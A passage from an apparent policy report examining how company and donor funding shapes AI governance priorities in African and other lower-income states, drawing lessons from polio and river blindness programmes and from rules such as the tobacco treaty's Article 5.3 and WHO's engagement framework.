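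Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, thinks philanthropy shares the blame. In a foreword to the Index, he writes that the field has too often backed curricula, meetings and literacy campaigns, "the work that is measurable, fundable, and less contested", and has been slower to pay for disclosure, independent oversight and ways for people to challenge decisions. Dhar is criticising his own field and knows how foundations choose their grants, but his view is still an opinion because Adams and colleagues did not record who had paid for each country's policies.

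Dhar instead attributes the weakness of the rules mainly to developing countries' lack of bargaining power, since they depend on the technology they regulate and cannot replace it. When a developing country's framework in the Index covered a topic, the coverage was non-binding 78% of the time, compared with 42% for developed countries. The developing group is broader than lower-income states, because it includes countries as rich as Singapore and Saudi Arabia. Peru, an upper-middle-income state, is an exception to the non-binding pattern. Its 2025 decree is binding, bans deceptive uses of AI and requires human rights assessments for high-risk systems, including those used in hiring.

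Adams and colleagues built the Index around human rights and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, with funding from Canada's IDRC, Britain's FCDO and others. It is therefore better at detecting neglect of workers than of catastrophic risks, which are absent from its ten main findings.

### Lists copied from elsewhere

Much of Nigeria's risk list clearly draws on the work of two consultancies, PwC and KPMG, whose lists closely match at least 11 of its 25 factors. FMCIDE credits PwC with dividing national risks into economic, ethical and societal ones, and the ministry uses the same three headings plus a fourth for AI models. Six of the factors match PwC's examples, including job displacement, goal misalignment and loss of institutional knowledge. Five more, such as data integrity and model accuracy, match a list that KPMG drew from a survey of business executives.

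Copying also explains some odd entries. The national strategy lists "Unable to quantify ROI" (return on investment), a finance director's problem, alongside existential risk. KPMG's list included fairness, but the ministry left it out of its own 25 factors and dealt with bias elsewhere in the chapter.

A ministry that copies a consultancy's list of AI risks can adopt a commercial outlook without receiving any company funding. PwC and KPMG sell advice to companies that use AI, so their lists start from what could go wrong for those companies. People who label images for foreign contractors are not their clients. Copying could therefore explain the missing row on data-labelling at least as well as company funding does.

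The African Union borrowed too, but less. Its safety section cites a British government paper for a set of threats in the digital world, in politics and in physical systems such as power grids. Its main risk list has a structure of its own. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, compare it with the EU's AI Act, which grades uses of AI from minimal to unacceptable risk. The African Union instead groups risks by what they damage:

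- The environment, through carbon emissions, water use and electronic waste.
- People whose data or treatment depends on an AI system, through bias and loss of privacy.
- The structure of society, through job loss, gender inequality and unequal access to AI.
- African values, through disinformation, foreign influence and misuse of indigenous knowledge.

Okolo and Raji connect the environmental group to Africa's experience of pollution from mining and oil. They also cite critics who warn that copied European rules may not suit local conditions.

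Contributors to the African Union's continental strategy, however, were not isolated from international debates. Those named include Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Center on AI Governance, led the Index and co-wrote the 2025 paper on African AI safety. A small group of experts can strongly influence which risks appear in several supposedly independent texts. This is easier to defend when the experts know the region well, but it means that the same risk appearing in three documents does not reflect three separate judgements.

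### What officials could read in the news

Ministers and their staff also learn about AI from the news, and companies and foreign agencies write some of it. *AI Hype Through an African Lens* (Nkoala, Matsilele and colleagues, 2025) studied online articles from 26 African countries, published between June 2022 and December 2023. Of the 7,699 articles that mentioned AI in the headline, 73% came from South Africa and Nigeria. The study therefore took random samples from the countries with the most articles, and ended up with 724 articles that the team could read.

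Western news organisations supplied 21% of the articles and individual Western journalists another 5%. African journalists, outlets and content creators supplied 29%. Press releases made up 9%, and researchers wrote 4%. These figures don't support the paper's claim that Western authors dominate the coverage, since African contributors supplied more articles than Western ones. The categories are also rough, since in a separate count by author, AFP, Reuters, the BBC and CNN together account for 24%, more than the 21% given for all Western news organisations.

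Technology sections carried 36% of the articles that Nkoala and colleagues studied, and business sections carried 19%. "Google", "Microsoft" and "ChatGPT" were among the most common words, while "Africa" and "African" were much less prominent than the researchers had expected. They found plenty of alarm about job losses, deepfakes and misinformation, but more optimism.

This matches Nigeria's risk chapter fairly well. The chapter lists job loss and misinformation, which were both in the news. Foreign news may also have contributed to its inclusion of existential risk. An AFP story that ran in Ghana reported criticism of the open letter in which Elon Musk and others warned about advanced AI. The dates also fit, because the sample ends less than four months before the workshop in Abuja.

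But Nkoala and colleagues examined only the articles. They did not ask officials what they had read or compare news coverage with policy, and the same events could have led both journalists and officials to raise job loss. News coverage is therefore the least tested of the explanations. Imitation has the best documentary evidence, at least for Nigeria, because the ministry cites the lists it used. The wish for growth best explains which items on those lists come with a plan. Company influence remains a plausible explanation for the missing row on foreign suppliers, and it may also have worked indirectly, through press releases and consultants' reports that officials found for themselves.

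This evidence comes from published texts, which may omit what worries governments most. Tombe and Kilungu report that African policymakers take autonomous weapons very seriously but discuss them largely in private. A digital ministry's strategy can therefore leave out a risk that the president considers a priority.

### The case for working on catastrophic risk

Some researchers and funders want lower-income states to pay more attention to the risk that very capable AI could escape human control and do damage on a global scale. AI companies' training and policy advice seldom cover this risk. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) rejects the usual reply that these states can do little about it because they do not build such systems. Abungu, Malonza and Adan belong to the ILINA Program, a research group based in Nairobi.

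The first of their four claims is that some of these countries could host the computers on which developers train dangerous systems. The host government could then inspect or restrict what developers did with them. India had already built 18 supercomputers under a national programme, and four of them were among the world's 500 fastest.

The second claim concerns human feedback, a training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Companies often hire these raters in poorer countries, whose governments could set rules for the work. All three risk lists omit this kind of labour. Labour inspectors would want to know what the raters earn and what disturbing material they have to read, and safety researchers would want to know what they are teaching the model. A ministry that knew where the work took place could start investigating both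 the working conditions and the effects on the model.

Third, some developers release their models for anyone to download. A group in Lagos or Bangalore could train such a model further, perhaps making it dangerous, even if the original developer is in California. Fourth, poorer countries have often influenced international agreements, especially when they act together. Abungu and colleagues point to negotiations on intellectual property, where these countries argued that public health matters more than drug patents. They also discuss how the claim that cutting carbon emissions would hold back growth affected climate talks.

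Drawing on the climate example, the ILINA researchers suggest that poorer countries might resist an international agreement to slow down highly capable AI if they came to see it as essential to their development. Nigeria's draft already comes close to treating AI as essential. FMCIDE calls it a "developmental equaliser" there and predicts that the nations that lead in applying it "will rule the emerging world". If the researchers are right, advice that presents AI mainly as an opportunity could affect global safety as well as local priorities.

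The paper's argument is strongest for a few large or rich states. India could host important computers, as could Singapore, a high-income country the paper also discusses, but a small lower-income state probably could not. For such a state, only the claim about coalitions is strong, and joining a coalition requires a few good diplomats rather than a safety agency. The paper assumes that highly capable AI is dangerous and refers readers to other sources for the argument.

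The largest funder in the field had also shown little interest in these countries. Abungu and colleagues noted that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, preferred specialists in the United States, the EU, Britain or China when recruiting AI policy staff in 2023. At that time, the funders most concerned with catastrophe were therefore more likely to overlook ministries in lower-income countries than to capture them.

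### An African safety institute and the displacement objection

Since 2023 several rich countries have set up AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that study and test advanced models. Africa had none when Segun and colleagues published their paper in 2025. They found that only 26.8% of the African states measured had taken any concrete action on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. They propose five things:

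- A policy approach that starts with the rights of the people most exposed to AI's social and economic harms.
- An African AI safety institute.
- Public education about AI.
- An early warning system, with tests for AI models in more than 25 African languages.
- An annual African Union forum on AI safety and security.

The African Union's 2024 AI strategy calls for a centre of excellence on AI safety and security, an annual conference and an expert group on peace and security.

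Critics object that such work takes attention from harms that people already suffer. In the staff-day model, help with one subject could leave a small ministry less time for others, whether the help comes from a safety charity or a company. Segun and colleagues raise a version of this objection themselves, warning that if powerful states concentrate on the technical side of safety, international rules may neglect social and economic effects that would hit Africa harder.

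The Index partly supports the objection. About 30 countries gained a framework on AI safety and security between the two editions, including Nigeria, Ethiopia and Côte d'Ivoire. Much of this work deals with technical matters such as reliability and protection from attack. By contrast, Adams and colleagues found only 49 countries with a framework on AI-enabled misinformation and violence, and only 29 of those had done anything to implement it.

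But a gap between two subjects doesn't prove that one displaced the other. The average number of topics in developing countries' national frameworks rose from 2.5 to 4.7 over the same period. If safety had simply pushed other subjects out, the total should have stayed about the same. The objection could still be true of staff time, which the Index doesn't measure.

Whether the two kinds of work compete also depends on what a safety institute does. Segun and colleagues use "safety" broadly, to include election deepfakes, surveillance and lost jobs as well as loss of control. An institute that tested chatbots in Hausa or Amharic would mainly find present harms, such as bad medical advice, and its staff would learn skills they could use on more dangerous models later. It would have much less to offer a health ministry if it studied only the most advanced systems. The researchers also overlap,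 since Abungu and Adan wrote the ILINA paper and co-wrote the broader one.

A continental institute would also take fewer people from each ministry than a national one. The main question for a government is then who pays for it and who writes its research plan. Public funders are already involved in this debate. The 2025 paper has a co-author who works for IDRC, which also helped pay for the Index. IDRC's interest in a broad definition of safety may be sensible, but it is still a funder's preference.

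### A comparison of funded and unfunded states

None of this research compares the priorities of states that received company help with those of similar states that did not. The Index would be a good starting point for such a comparison because it assessed 130 countries in both editions. The second edition covers policies from November 2023 onwards, so the first provides a baseline from before Google published "AI Sprinters" and Nigeria held its workshop.

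A researcher would first need a dated record of which governments received drafting help, training or sponsored meetings, and who provided them. She could then compare a subject companies like to fund, such as skills, with one that could cost them money, such as worker protection. The following figures are invented.

| | Skills frameworks, before and after | Worker protection, before and after | Change in the gap |
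|---|---|---|---|
| States with company help | 30% to 60% | 10% to 20% | Up 20 points |
| States without it | 30% to 50% | 10% to 25% | Up 5 points |

In this example, the gap between the two subjects grew by 15 points more in the states with company help. Comparing two subjects within each state removes the effect of anything that raises interest in AI policy generally, such as the arrival of ChatGPT. The separate columns matter because the same gap could have arisen even if worker protection had grown equally in both groups. In that case, the companies would have added work on skills without any visible harm to workers.

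Coders should read the policies without knowing who funded them. They should also record whether each risk comes with a budget, a responsible office or a binding rule, because otherwise Nigeria would get full credit just for mentioning existential risk. The researcher would also have to allow for changes in the Index's method between editions.

The biggest difficulty is that companies choose which governments to help. A government that already cares more about skills than about workers may attract more offers, which would produce the same figures even if the help had no influence. Comparing trends from before the help began would reduce this problem but require coding older policies, since the Index has only two editions. There may also be few truly unfunded states left, because officials in any of the African Development Bank's African member countries can apply for its Google-backed courses,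 and they attend the same regional meetings.

An experiment would avoid both problems and could test directly for agenda capture. Suppose 30 ministries applied for an expert adviser for a year. A funder could randomly assign ten to get an adviser on a subject the funder chose, ten to get an adviser who would work on whatever the ministry wanted, and ten to wait a year. Comparing the first group with the third would show what the help added, and comparing it with the second would show how far the funder's choice of subject had moved ministries away from their own priorities. With ten ministries in each group, the experiment would detect only large effects, so several funders would probably have to run it together.

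## What the funding builds and what remains when it stops

Donations can do a lot of good and still leave a government unable to manage without them. The best evidence for both comes from global health, where some programmes have run for decades and recently lost part of their funding.

### Polio and river blindness

In 1988, polio, a virus that can paralyse children for life, caused an estimated 350,000 cases in 125 countries. Governments then set out to eradicate it through the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), a partnership that now includes WHO and the Gates Foundation. GPEI (2025) reports that the number of children paralysed has fallen by 99%. Amzat, Razum and Kanmodi (2023), in *Polio‐philanthropy in Africa*, credit the effort with saving about 20 million people from paralysis.

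The Gates Foundation supplied about 35% of the polio eradication programme's budget in 2020, according to *Leveraging global investments for polio eradication to strengthen health systems’ resilience* (Tediosi, Villa and colleagues, 2024). Its share of the credit isn't necessarily the same, because the programme came to rely on the foundation more over time, and the number of countries reporting polio had already fallen to six by 2003. Out of slightly more than $18 billion in funding, the United States gave $3.8 billion between 1985 and 2020 and Britain gave $1.7 billion. India, Nigeria and Bangladesh contributed the time of health workers and volunteers.

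The foundation's money probably mattered most in the last and hardest places. When governments cut their contributions in 2025, the programme had to reduce its budget, which suggests that other donors would not have replaced the foundation's share either.

The realistic alternative to the polio eradication programme was routine vaccination at clinics. Poorer countries had been getting polio vaccine since the 1970s, yet the disease still paralysed more than a thousand children a day in the late 1980s. A light campaign staffed largely by volunteers was enough to end polio in the Americas by 1994, as Closser, Neel and colleagues (2024) recount in *From legacy to integration in the Global Polio Eradication Initiative*. In Africa and South Asia, where health systems were weaker, the programme had to build its own network of laboratories and staff.

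Company gifts have had large effects too. River blindness, a parasitic disease spread by biting flies, causes severe itching as well as blindness. In 1987 the American drug company Merck promised to donate Mectizan, which treats the disease, "as much as needed, for as long as needed". The Mectizan Donation Program's *2025 Annual Highlights* (2026) counts five billion treatments since then. It also lists Niger and four upper-middle-income states in Latin America as having eliminated the disease.

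*African Programme for Onchocerciasis Control 1995–2015* (Coffeng, Stolk and colleagues, 2013) uses a computer model to estimate that mass treatment in 16 African countries saved 8.2 million DALYs, or years of healthy life, between 1995 and 2010. The plausible range is 6.0 to 9.8 million. The treatment cost donors, governments and charities about $257 million, or $31 per DALY.

That figure excludes the price of the drug. *Reaching the London Declaration on Neglected Tropical Diseases Goals for Onchocerciasis* assumes a commercial price of $1.50 a tablet and 2.8 tablets per treatment, or $4.20 per treatment. At that price, the roughly 500 million treatments in Coffeng's study would have cost $2.1 billion, and the cost per DALY would have been nearly $290. Merck's gift was therefore worth about eight times what everyone else spent, although the company probably makes the tablets for much less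 than it could charge.

Coffeng and colleagues compared mass treatment with no treatment at all, which is a fair baseline for most of these countries. Before Merck's gift, the only established programme sprayed insecticide over rivers in 11 West African countries. According to *Onchocerciasis and trachoma control*, neither the method nor the available money would have allowed it to expand to the other affected countries. Merck deserves less of the credit in Niger. Devex's *Niger becomes first African country to eliminate onchocerciasis* reports that infection was already low when mass treatment began there in 2008. The campaign mainly targeted another parasite, but it helped clear the last pockets of river blindness.

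Company-funded AI training has had no results like these so far. But the health programmes show that a company or foundation can do a great deal of good with a gift that a poor government could not have bought.

### How governments come to depend on donors

One route to dependency is crowding out, in which a government spends less of its own money on something because a donor is paying. The best-known estimate is from Lu and colleagues' *Public financing of health in developing countries* (*The Lancet*, 2010). They subtracted the aid each government received from its health spending between 1995 and 2006, then tested how the remaining domestic spending changed as aid rose. Each extra dollar of aid to a government was associated with a fall of between $0.43 and $1.14 in its own health spending, while aid to non-governmental organisations was associated with a rise in that spending.

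Subtracting donor-reported aid from a government's total spending can understate the government's own contribution. Suppose a government spends $100 million on health and donors report giving it $20 million, so its own contribution appears to be $80 million. The next year it again spends $100 million, but donors report $30 million, of which $10 million never passed through the government's budget. Its own contribution now appears to have fallen to $70 million, even though it has cut nothing.

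Batniji and Bendavid reanalysed the data in 2012 and found that a few outlying and unreliable figures could account for the result. The economist David Roodman questioned whether the statistical method had separated cause from effect. Crowding out is plausible, but the 43-cent estimate is not settled.

Even real crowding out can be a sign that a government is still setting its own priorities. But if a government moves its own money from clinics to schools because a donor is funding the clinics, it has to take that money back from the schools when the donor leaves. Moving money this way can therefore make a country more dependent on donors, even as it eases concerns about agenda capture.

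Dependency can also result from losing staff. The Polio Transition Independent Monitoring Board, in *The lost art of future-proofing* (2025), reports that trained surveillance officers are hard to keep because donor programmes pay more than governments do, though it doesn't count how many have left. When an experienced officer resigns, the government loses her knowledge, whereas it would still have a laboratory after leaving it half-used for a year.

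A donor may be the only funder of a function. The table compares the polio programme's average yearly spending in selected countries from 2018 to 2022 with what their governments spent on health from domestic sources in 2020, using figures from Tediosi and colleagues.

| Country | Polio programme's yearly funding | As a share of government health spending |
|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | $87.0 million | 36.4% |
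| South Sudan | $9.9 million | 35.5% |
| Chad | $9.6 million | 9.6% |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | $23.7 million | 7.5% |
| Ethiopia | $16.3 million | 1.7% |
| India | $15.8 million | 0.1% |
| Iraq (upper-middle-income) | $5.4 million | 0.1% |

India received more money than South Sudan but could easily replace it. South Sudan would have had to raise its health budget by more than a third to keep the work going.

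### Handing polio work to governments

Polio officials began planning in the mid-2010s for governments to take over the programme's staff, laboratories and surveillance. They knew that after smallpox was eradicated, countries had lost much of the local knowledge and capacity that made eradication possible, because nobody had planned to keep paying for them.

Officials interviewed by Closser and colleagues said the planning soon ran into a disagreement about money. Some donors objected to the word "legacy", fearing it committed them to paying indefinitely, so the polio programme adopted "transition" instead. Many WHO and UNICEF staff thought rich countries had a moral duty to keep paying. This left countries preparing for a handover without knowing who would fund it. Tediosi and colleagues found that neither the programme nor WHO had a formal exit strategy, unlike the Global Fund and the vaccine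 alliance Gavi, which withdraw their support in stages.

The programme's methods also made the handover hard. Its leaders wanted quick, standardised campaigns, so they built parallel services where government ones were weak. One interviewee complained that the leadership saw everything in terms of control, while another thought this command structure explained the programme's extraordinary achievements. Both may be right, because a system that can work without the local ministry is faster to build but harder for the ministry to absorb.

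The monitoring board has seen that in some countries that have lost polio money, surveillance has gone back to district officers who used to receive extra payments for reporting cases and sending specimens. Without the payments, their enthusiasm has faded and the quality of the work has declined. One programme leader told the board that when the money does not go into a country's general surveillance system, "it becomes a liability". Across Africa and the Eastern Mediterranean, only a handful of countries pay at least 40% of the cost of core polio work.

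Some handovers have gone better, as in WHO's South-East Asia region, where governments run most of the key activities. WHO's regional director for the Eastern Mediterranean said in May 2026 that Iraq, Libya and Syria had moved polio work onto their own budgets (Shetty 2026, *Polio Eradication Needs Political Commitment as Conflict Makes Vaccination ‘Impossible’*). But Iraq and Libya are upper-middle-income states that received little from the programme. The claim about Syria is doubtful, because the Polio Transition Independent Monitoring Board found seven months earlier that international partners supported nearly all the country's surveillance and vaccination campaigns.

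A project can also leave behind trust, which does not appear in any budget. In Nigeria's Bauchi State, a community organiser called Rabi'u Baswua persuaded a reluctant household head to accept polio vaccination by asking a respected Islamic leader to talk to him. *The Fight To Save What Polio Eradication Built* (Adepoju, 2026) reports that people in the settlement still phone Baswua about health problems more than a year after the project ended. That trust now depends on him continuing to take their calls.

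### The aid cuts of 2025 and 2026

Foreign aid can disappear just as quickly as a foundation's grants. The polio programme's budget fell by 30% for 2026, and Reuters' *Ending polio still possible, health officials say, as funding cut by 30%* (2025) attributes most of the shortfall to aid cuts by the United States and other rich governments. Osborne (2025), in *Rethinking global health financing*, argues that donors' money is voluntary and can "evaporate overnight", whereas taxes rest on political accountability, but he is describing a country's own taxes, not aid from another country's taxpayers.

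In some places, services suffered immediately. In Yemen, 54 health facilities closed after the United States withdrew its support in March 2025. WHO had 9.4% fewer staff by December 2025 and expected to lose nearly a quarter by mid-2026, according to Health Policy Watch. Its team that ensures laboratories store poliovirus safely shrank from five people to one. WHO still reported progress in 2025, for example in mental health support during emergencies, but acknowledged slower programmes and less technical support for countries, according to Global Issues' *WHO says billions saw health gains in 2025 despite funding cuts* (2026).

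Company gifts proved steadier than aid but could not replace it. Merck continued to offer its drug for free, yet the number of river blindness and related treatments approved fell by 14% in 2025. Angola and Mozambique suspended their applications because they lacked money to deliver the tablets, and Ghana, Tanzania and Togo cut treatment from two rounds a year to one. Part of the fall was due to timing, as approvals for Guinea and Nigeria slipped into 2026. Some governments found ways to save money, such as Tanzania, which added other health services to its treatment campaigns.

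The effect on disease is less clear. Afghanistan had 42 cases of wild polio by late October 2026, twice as many as in all of 2025, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026). But Afghan health authorities blame the rise on large numbers of refugees returning from Pakistan, where the virus also circulates. This evidence doesn't show that the budget cuts caused the rise, although responding to it will be harder with a smaller programme.

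### Dependency in AI governance

AI governance is too new for anyone to have observed a large funder leaving. The table separates what researchers have documented from predictions, which are either their own or based on this comparison with health.

| Route to dependency | Evidence from health | Evidence from AI governance |
|---|---|---|
| The government cuts its own spending | Estimated, but disputed | Predicted |
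| Trained staff leave | Documented, without good counts | Departures documented; moves to the companies that paid for training predicted |
| Only donors pay for a function | Documented | Strategies without budgets documented; their collapse when donors leave predicted |
| A free product later carries a price | Merck's open-ended promise avoids this | Time-limited free offers documented; unaffordable bills predicted |

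Crowding out is probably the least urgent problem, because most governments spend so little on AI oversight that there is little to displace. Donor funding could still delay a government's first budget for it. A finance minister has little reason to pay for a national course when Google and the African Development Bank already train officials for free.

Price is a more serious concern. Okolo warns that a company may offer a government low costs for the first couple of years, after which growing use makes the system unaffordable. She does not name a government to which this has happened, but her prediction is reasonable because free AI offers, such as Google's free year for students, often have a time limit.

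A ministry might stay with a supplier after the free period because switching costs too much upfront. In an invented example, a ministry runs a benefits chatbot on donated cloud credits for two years and then gets a bill for $80,000 a year. A competitor would charge $56,000, but moving the data, rewriting the software and retraining staff would cost $100,000. The ministry would save $24,000 a year by switching, so it would need more than four years to recover the cost. A ministry that gets its money one year at a time will probably pay the higher bill. Its supplier can therefore charge more than the market price without losing the customer.

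Merck could promise free tablets for as long as necessary partly because the need should end when the disease does. A successful chatbot gets more users every year, so the same promise would cost an AI company much more. The company may also get data in return. Okolo points out that companies want local data to improve their models, and that officials may sign away access because they lack the expertise to understand a clause. In recent drafts, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt name dependence on American companies as a threat.

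Losing staff could do more damage in AI regulation than in health. A nurse who leaves a public clinic for a charity still treats patients, often in the same district, but an inspector who leaves a data protection authority for a cloud company takes her knowledge of the regulator to a firm it is supposed to supervise. The OECD reports that skilled people are leaving African governments, but it does not track where they go. Training such as Microsoft's in Nigeria presumably makes officials more attractive to private employers. That benefits the officials and perhaps the country, but the regulator may have to train new staff.

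Strategies without detailed budgets, such as Zimbabwe's, are already common. The comparison with health is partly reassuring, because a law stays in force when a grant ends, whereas a vaccination programme has to reach new babies every year. A government can also leave a rule unused and enforce it later. But it still needs people to investigate complaints, and if a donor pays their salaries, enforcement could stop when the funding ends, even though the law remains in force.

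### Institutions or single interventions?

The usual answer to dependency is to fund institutions. The Center for Global Development (CGD), a think tank, makes this case for health in a blog post, *New AI Philanthropy Should Fund Country Health Partnerships, Not Just Interventions*. The post estimates that the AI boom could lead to $37 billion to $100 billion a year in philanthropic spending. It argues that single programmes "buy interventions that stop when the money stops", while institutions keep producing benefits after donors leave.

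Under the proposal, donors would spend $50 million a year helping about 30 governments set up bodies that decide which treatments are worth paying for. They would also put $2.5 billion a year directly into the budgets of six to ten low-income countries. To discourage governments from replacing their own health spending with aid, each country's support could not exceed half of what its government spends on health. At that limit, a government that cut its own spending by a dollar would also lose 50 cents of aid.

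The estimated return on the $50 million is large but speculative. CGD assumes that half the new bodies fail, that each of the 15 successful ones spends $2 million a year, and that they do as well as India's, which produced $9 of benefit for each dollar spent. This gives $270 million in benefits a year, more than five times the original outlay. But India has 1.4 billion people, so one good decision there affects a great many patients. A similar office in Malawi would cost nearly as much to run and have far less spending to improve. The post's author also discloses that he has managed the network whose work he wants donors to expand.

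The first argument for narrow programmes is that they cost less. CGD estimates that money paid into the budgets of low-income countries would save a year of healthy life for about $200, and concedes that bed nets are cheaper. River blindness treatment cost donors and governments $31 per year of healthy life saved, although only because Merck donated the drug. Narrow programmes are also easier to check, because a donor can count bed nets and test children for malaria, while improvements to a health ministry may take ten years to produce measurable results. And if a narrow programme eradicates a disease, as happened with smallpox, the benefit is permanent even if everything the programme built disappears.

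Institutions do not always outlast their funders. African countries built a shared system for monitoring many diseases at once, the kind of investment that critics of single-disease programmes recommend. The polio monitoring board found that the system worked at scale when it had enough money, but that its performance declined when outside funding ended. CGD reports that eight countries, including India and Rwanda, have used domestic money to build stronger bodies for setting health priorities. Whether a project lasts probably depends more on who pays the salaries after the grant ends than on whether the donor called it an institution.

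Tediosi and colleagues suggest dividing costs according to who benefits. Governments would take over planning and training first, because most of the benefit stays in the country, and global money would be kept for surveillance and outbreak response, which protect everyone. For AI, a government would plan to pay for its own legal drafters and inspectors, while outside funders could support shared work such as testing models in African languages, which no single country has enough reason to fund.

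The argument for funding institutions is stronger in AI than in health because AI risks can't be eradicated the way some diseases can be. Companies will release new products, and a ministry that has dealt with one kind of deepfake will need people who can deal with the next. But it is also harder to tell whether an AI institution is any good, since AI has no measure like a falling case count. A funder that pays for five years of a regulator's general budget might get a capable inspectorate or an office that never opens an investigation.

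Osborne describes a compromise from the health sector called the diagonal approach, in which donors use money for one disease to strengthen the wider system. An AI funder could pay for an audit of the software in one group of hospitals and have the regulator's own staff carry it out alongside outside experts. The hospitals would learn within months whether the software misjudged their patients. The regulator would have a few staff who knew how to do the next audit, but would keep them only if it could pay them after the experts left.

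## Rules that limit funders' influence

A government that depends on outside help can still decide whose help to take and on what terms. Global health has four main kinds of rule for making these decisions. The strictest keeps a company away from officials, and the mildest lets almost anyone give as long as the gift is public.

### Exclusion: Article 5.3 of the tobacco treaty

Article 5.3 of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, which has more than 180 parties, requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. The article is a single sentence, so most of the practical detail comes from guidelines that the parties adopted in 2008. Under the guidelines, officials should meet tobacco companies only when necessary to regulate them, and should do so openly. They should turn down partnerships, voluntary codes and company help with drafting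 policy. Nobody who works for the industry should sit on a body that makes tobacco policy.

The guidelines assume that the interests of tobacco companies and health ministries can't be reconciled. A tobacco company loses customers whenever a ministry reduces smoking, so the two have no shared goal for a gift to support. A similar rule for the alcohol industry would have required Lesotho and Malawi to refuse SABMiller's help with their alcohol policies.

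The treaty sets no penalty for ignoring the guidelines, so they can be enforced only where a country writes them into its own law. Kenya did this in its 2014 tobacco regulations, which restrict contact between officials and the industry. British American Tobacco's Kenyan company challenged the regulations in court for more than four years, until the Supreme Court dismissed its case in November 2019. The company also objected to other provisions, so the case doesn't show how much the restrictions on contact concerned it.

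Most countries apply Article 5.3 unevenly. In 2023, campaign groups scored 90 governments for the Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index and found some interference in every country. The article's effect on smoking is hard to isolate because governments that keep the industry at a distance also tend to raise tobacco taxes and ban tobacco advertising.

A company can get round the rule by approaching the finance or agriculture ministry, whose staff may think it applies only to health officials. It can also work through farmers' groups or a charity, as British American Tobacco planned to do with the liver charity in Beijing. Still, exclusion is the easiest rule for a small ministry to run from day to day, because an official can refuse an offer in one email without investigating it. The ministry faces a large expense only if the company sues.

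### Screening: WHO's engagement framework

Screening means judging each offer on its merits. WHO's member states argued for years about how to do this. At a 2013 board meeting, Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa wanted an ethics committee to oversee WHO's dealings with outside bodies (Reddy, Mazhar and Lencucha, 2018, *The financial sustainability of the World Health Organization and the political economy*). In 2016 the member states adopted the Framework of Engagement with Non-State Actors, which covers companies, foundations, charities and universities.

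Under the framework, WHO staff check who owns and funds an organisation, assess the risks and decide whether to work with it. WHO refuses tobacco and arms companies outright. It may take money from other companies, but not for setting health standards, and no programme should come to depend on a company's support. WHO doesn't borrow staff from companies.

An AI ministry could adopt those limits without the rest of the framework. They would allow a cloud company to pay for a basic computing course, but not for drafting the rules on cloud contracts or for an employee to work in the ministry.

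Checking offers takes up a large share of staff time in a state with few staff. If investigating one offer takes five days, two offers would use half of the 20 days available to the smallest ministry in the staff-day model. WHO has lawyers and a compliance office for this work. A ministry without them will probably accept the donor's description of itself with little screening.

### How money can pass around a screen

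The WHO Foundation, an independent body set up in 2020, uses WHO's logo and raises money from rich individuals and companies, including sources that WHO can't approach directly. In *Who funds the WHO Foundation?*, Maani, Adrion and Collin (2025) analysed the donations the foundation had disclosed up to the end of 2023.

| Period | Total donations | Anonymous gifts over $100,000 | All anonymous gifts |
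|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 to December 2021 | $28.2 million | 9.6% | 33.9% |
| 2022 | $38.4 million | 62.9% | 72.7% |
| 2023 | $16.1 million | 79.8% | 87.1% |
| Whole period | $82.8 million | 48.0% | 62.3% |

Maani and colleagues graded this record on the A to E scale that the news site openDemocracy uses for British think tanks, but raised the threshold for naming a donor to $100,000. The foundation fell from a B in the first period to a D in the next two. The D grades are not in doubt, but the B is debatable because it requires the foundation to name 85% of large donors by value, and they also give 16.8% as the share of large anonymous gifts in that period.

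WHO's director-general had said the foundation would bring in more money without conditions. Instead, the largest share of donations, just under $40 million, went to the foundation's own running costs, including one anonymous gift of over $11 million in 2023. Maani and colleagues put this share at about 56%, but $40 million is 48% of the total they report. Donors tied most of the rest to particular appeals, such as Covid-19 vaccines or Ukraine. Meta paid for work by WHO's department of communications and digital health while health officials were worried about misinformation on social media.

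The foundation's gift policy excludes only tobacco and firearms manufacturers, and doesn't mention alcohol, sugary drinks, vaping or fossil fuels. The figures don't prove that the foundation passed on money from a company that WHO would have refused, but outsiders can't rule it out because the donors are anonymous.

The foundation's chief executive has defended anonymity by saying that named donors attract requests for money and sometimes hostility. That is a fair reason for a private person to want anonymity, but a weak one for a body that offers companies "unparalleled access to WHO". WHO itself names every contributor and states the purpose of each contribution. The sums are also small next to WHO's budget of $4.4 billion for 2018 and 2019, so WHO has accepted a risk to its reputation for fairly little money.

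A ministry could make the mistake of screening its own gifts but taking advice from a non-profit that doesn't screen the gifts it receives. Google's charity, for example, gave money to Data Science Nigeria, which helped write a ministry's strategy, but not to the ministry itself. A useful rule would therefore require anyone who gives a ministry free advice to name their main funders.

### Distance: pooled funds

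In a pooled fund, donors pay into one account and somebody else chooses the projects. At the Global Fund, for instance, countries write proposals and an independent panel of experts reviews them. The fund has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002, so pooling can clearly work on a large scale. It is less clear that pooling frees governments to set their own priorities. Officials still know what the fund prefers to buy, and donors still limit it to three diseases, so no proposal about heart disease could succeed.

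A pooled fund protects a ministry's agenda only if its purpose is broad, such as "enforcing digital rules", and it could survive the loss of any one donor. If one company supplied $60 million of a $100 million fund, the managers would hesitate to approve an audit of that company's products, even if the company had no seat on the committee.

Donors can also avoid the pool. Governments let WHO's regular budget, which is in effect a pool of membership fees, shrink and gave earmarked money instead. Reddy and colleagues report that some donors earmarked their gifts because they suspected mismanagement, so a pool that can't account for its spending will lose its donors to projects they control.

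One proposal for WHO was a higher overhead charge on earmarked gifts. A ministry could similarly keep part of every gift for work it chooses. In the staff-day model, a ministry with 20 days of its own received 40 days for issue A, and ended up with 40 days on A and 20 on B. If it could keep a quarter of the gift, it would have 30 days that must go to A and 30 that it could put into B. The agenda would be as balanced as if the gift had come with no conditions. However, donors might take their money elsewhere, a risk that Reddy and colleagues note for WHO.

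Pooled funding also takes work to manage. Uganda and Mali created posts just to coordinate Global Fund grants, which a ministry with three people can't do. A regional fund would suit such a ministry better if the fund's staff helped it write the proposals.

### Disclosure: registers of gifts

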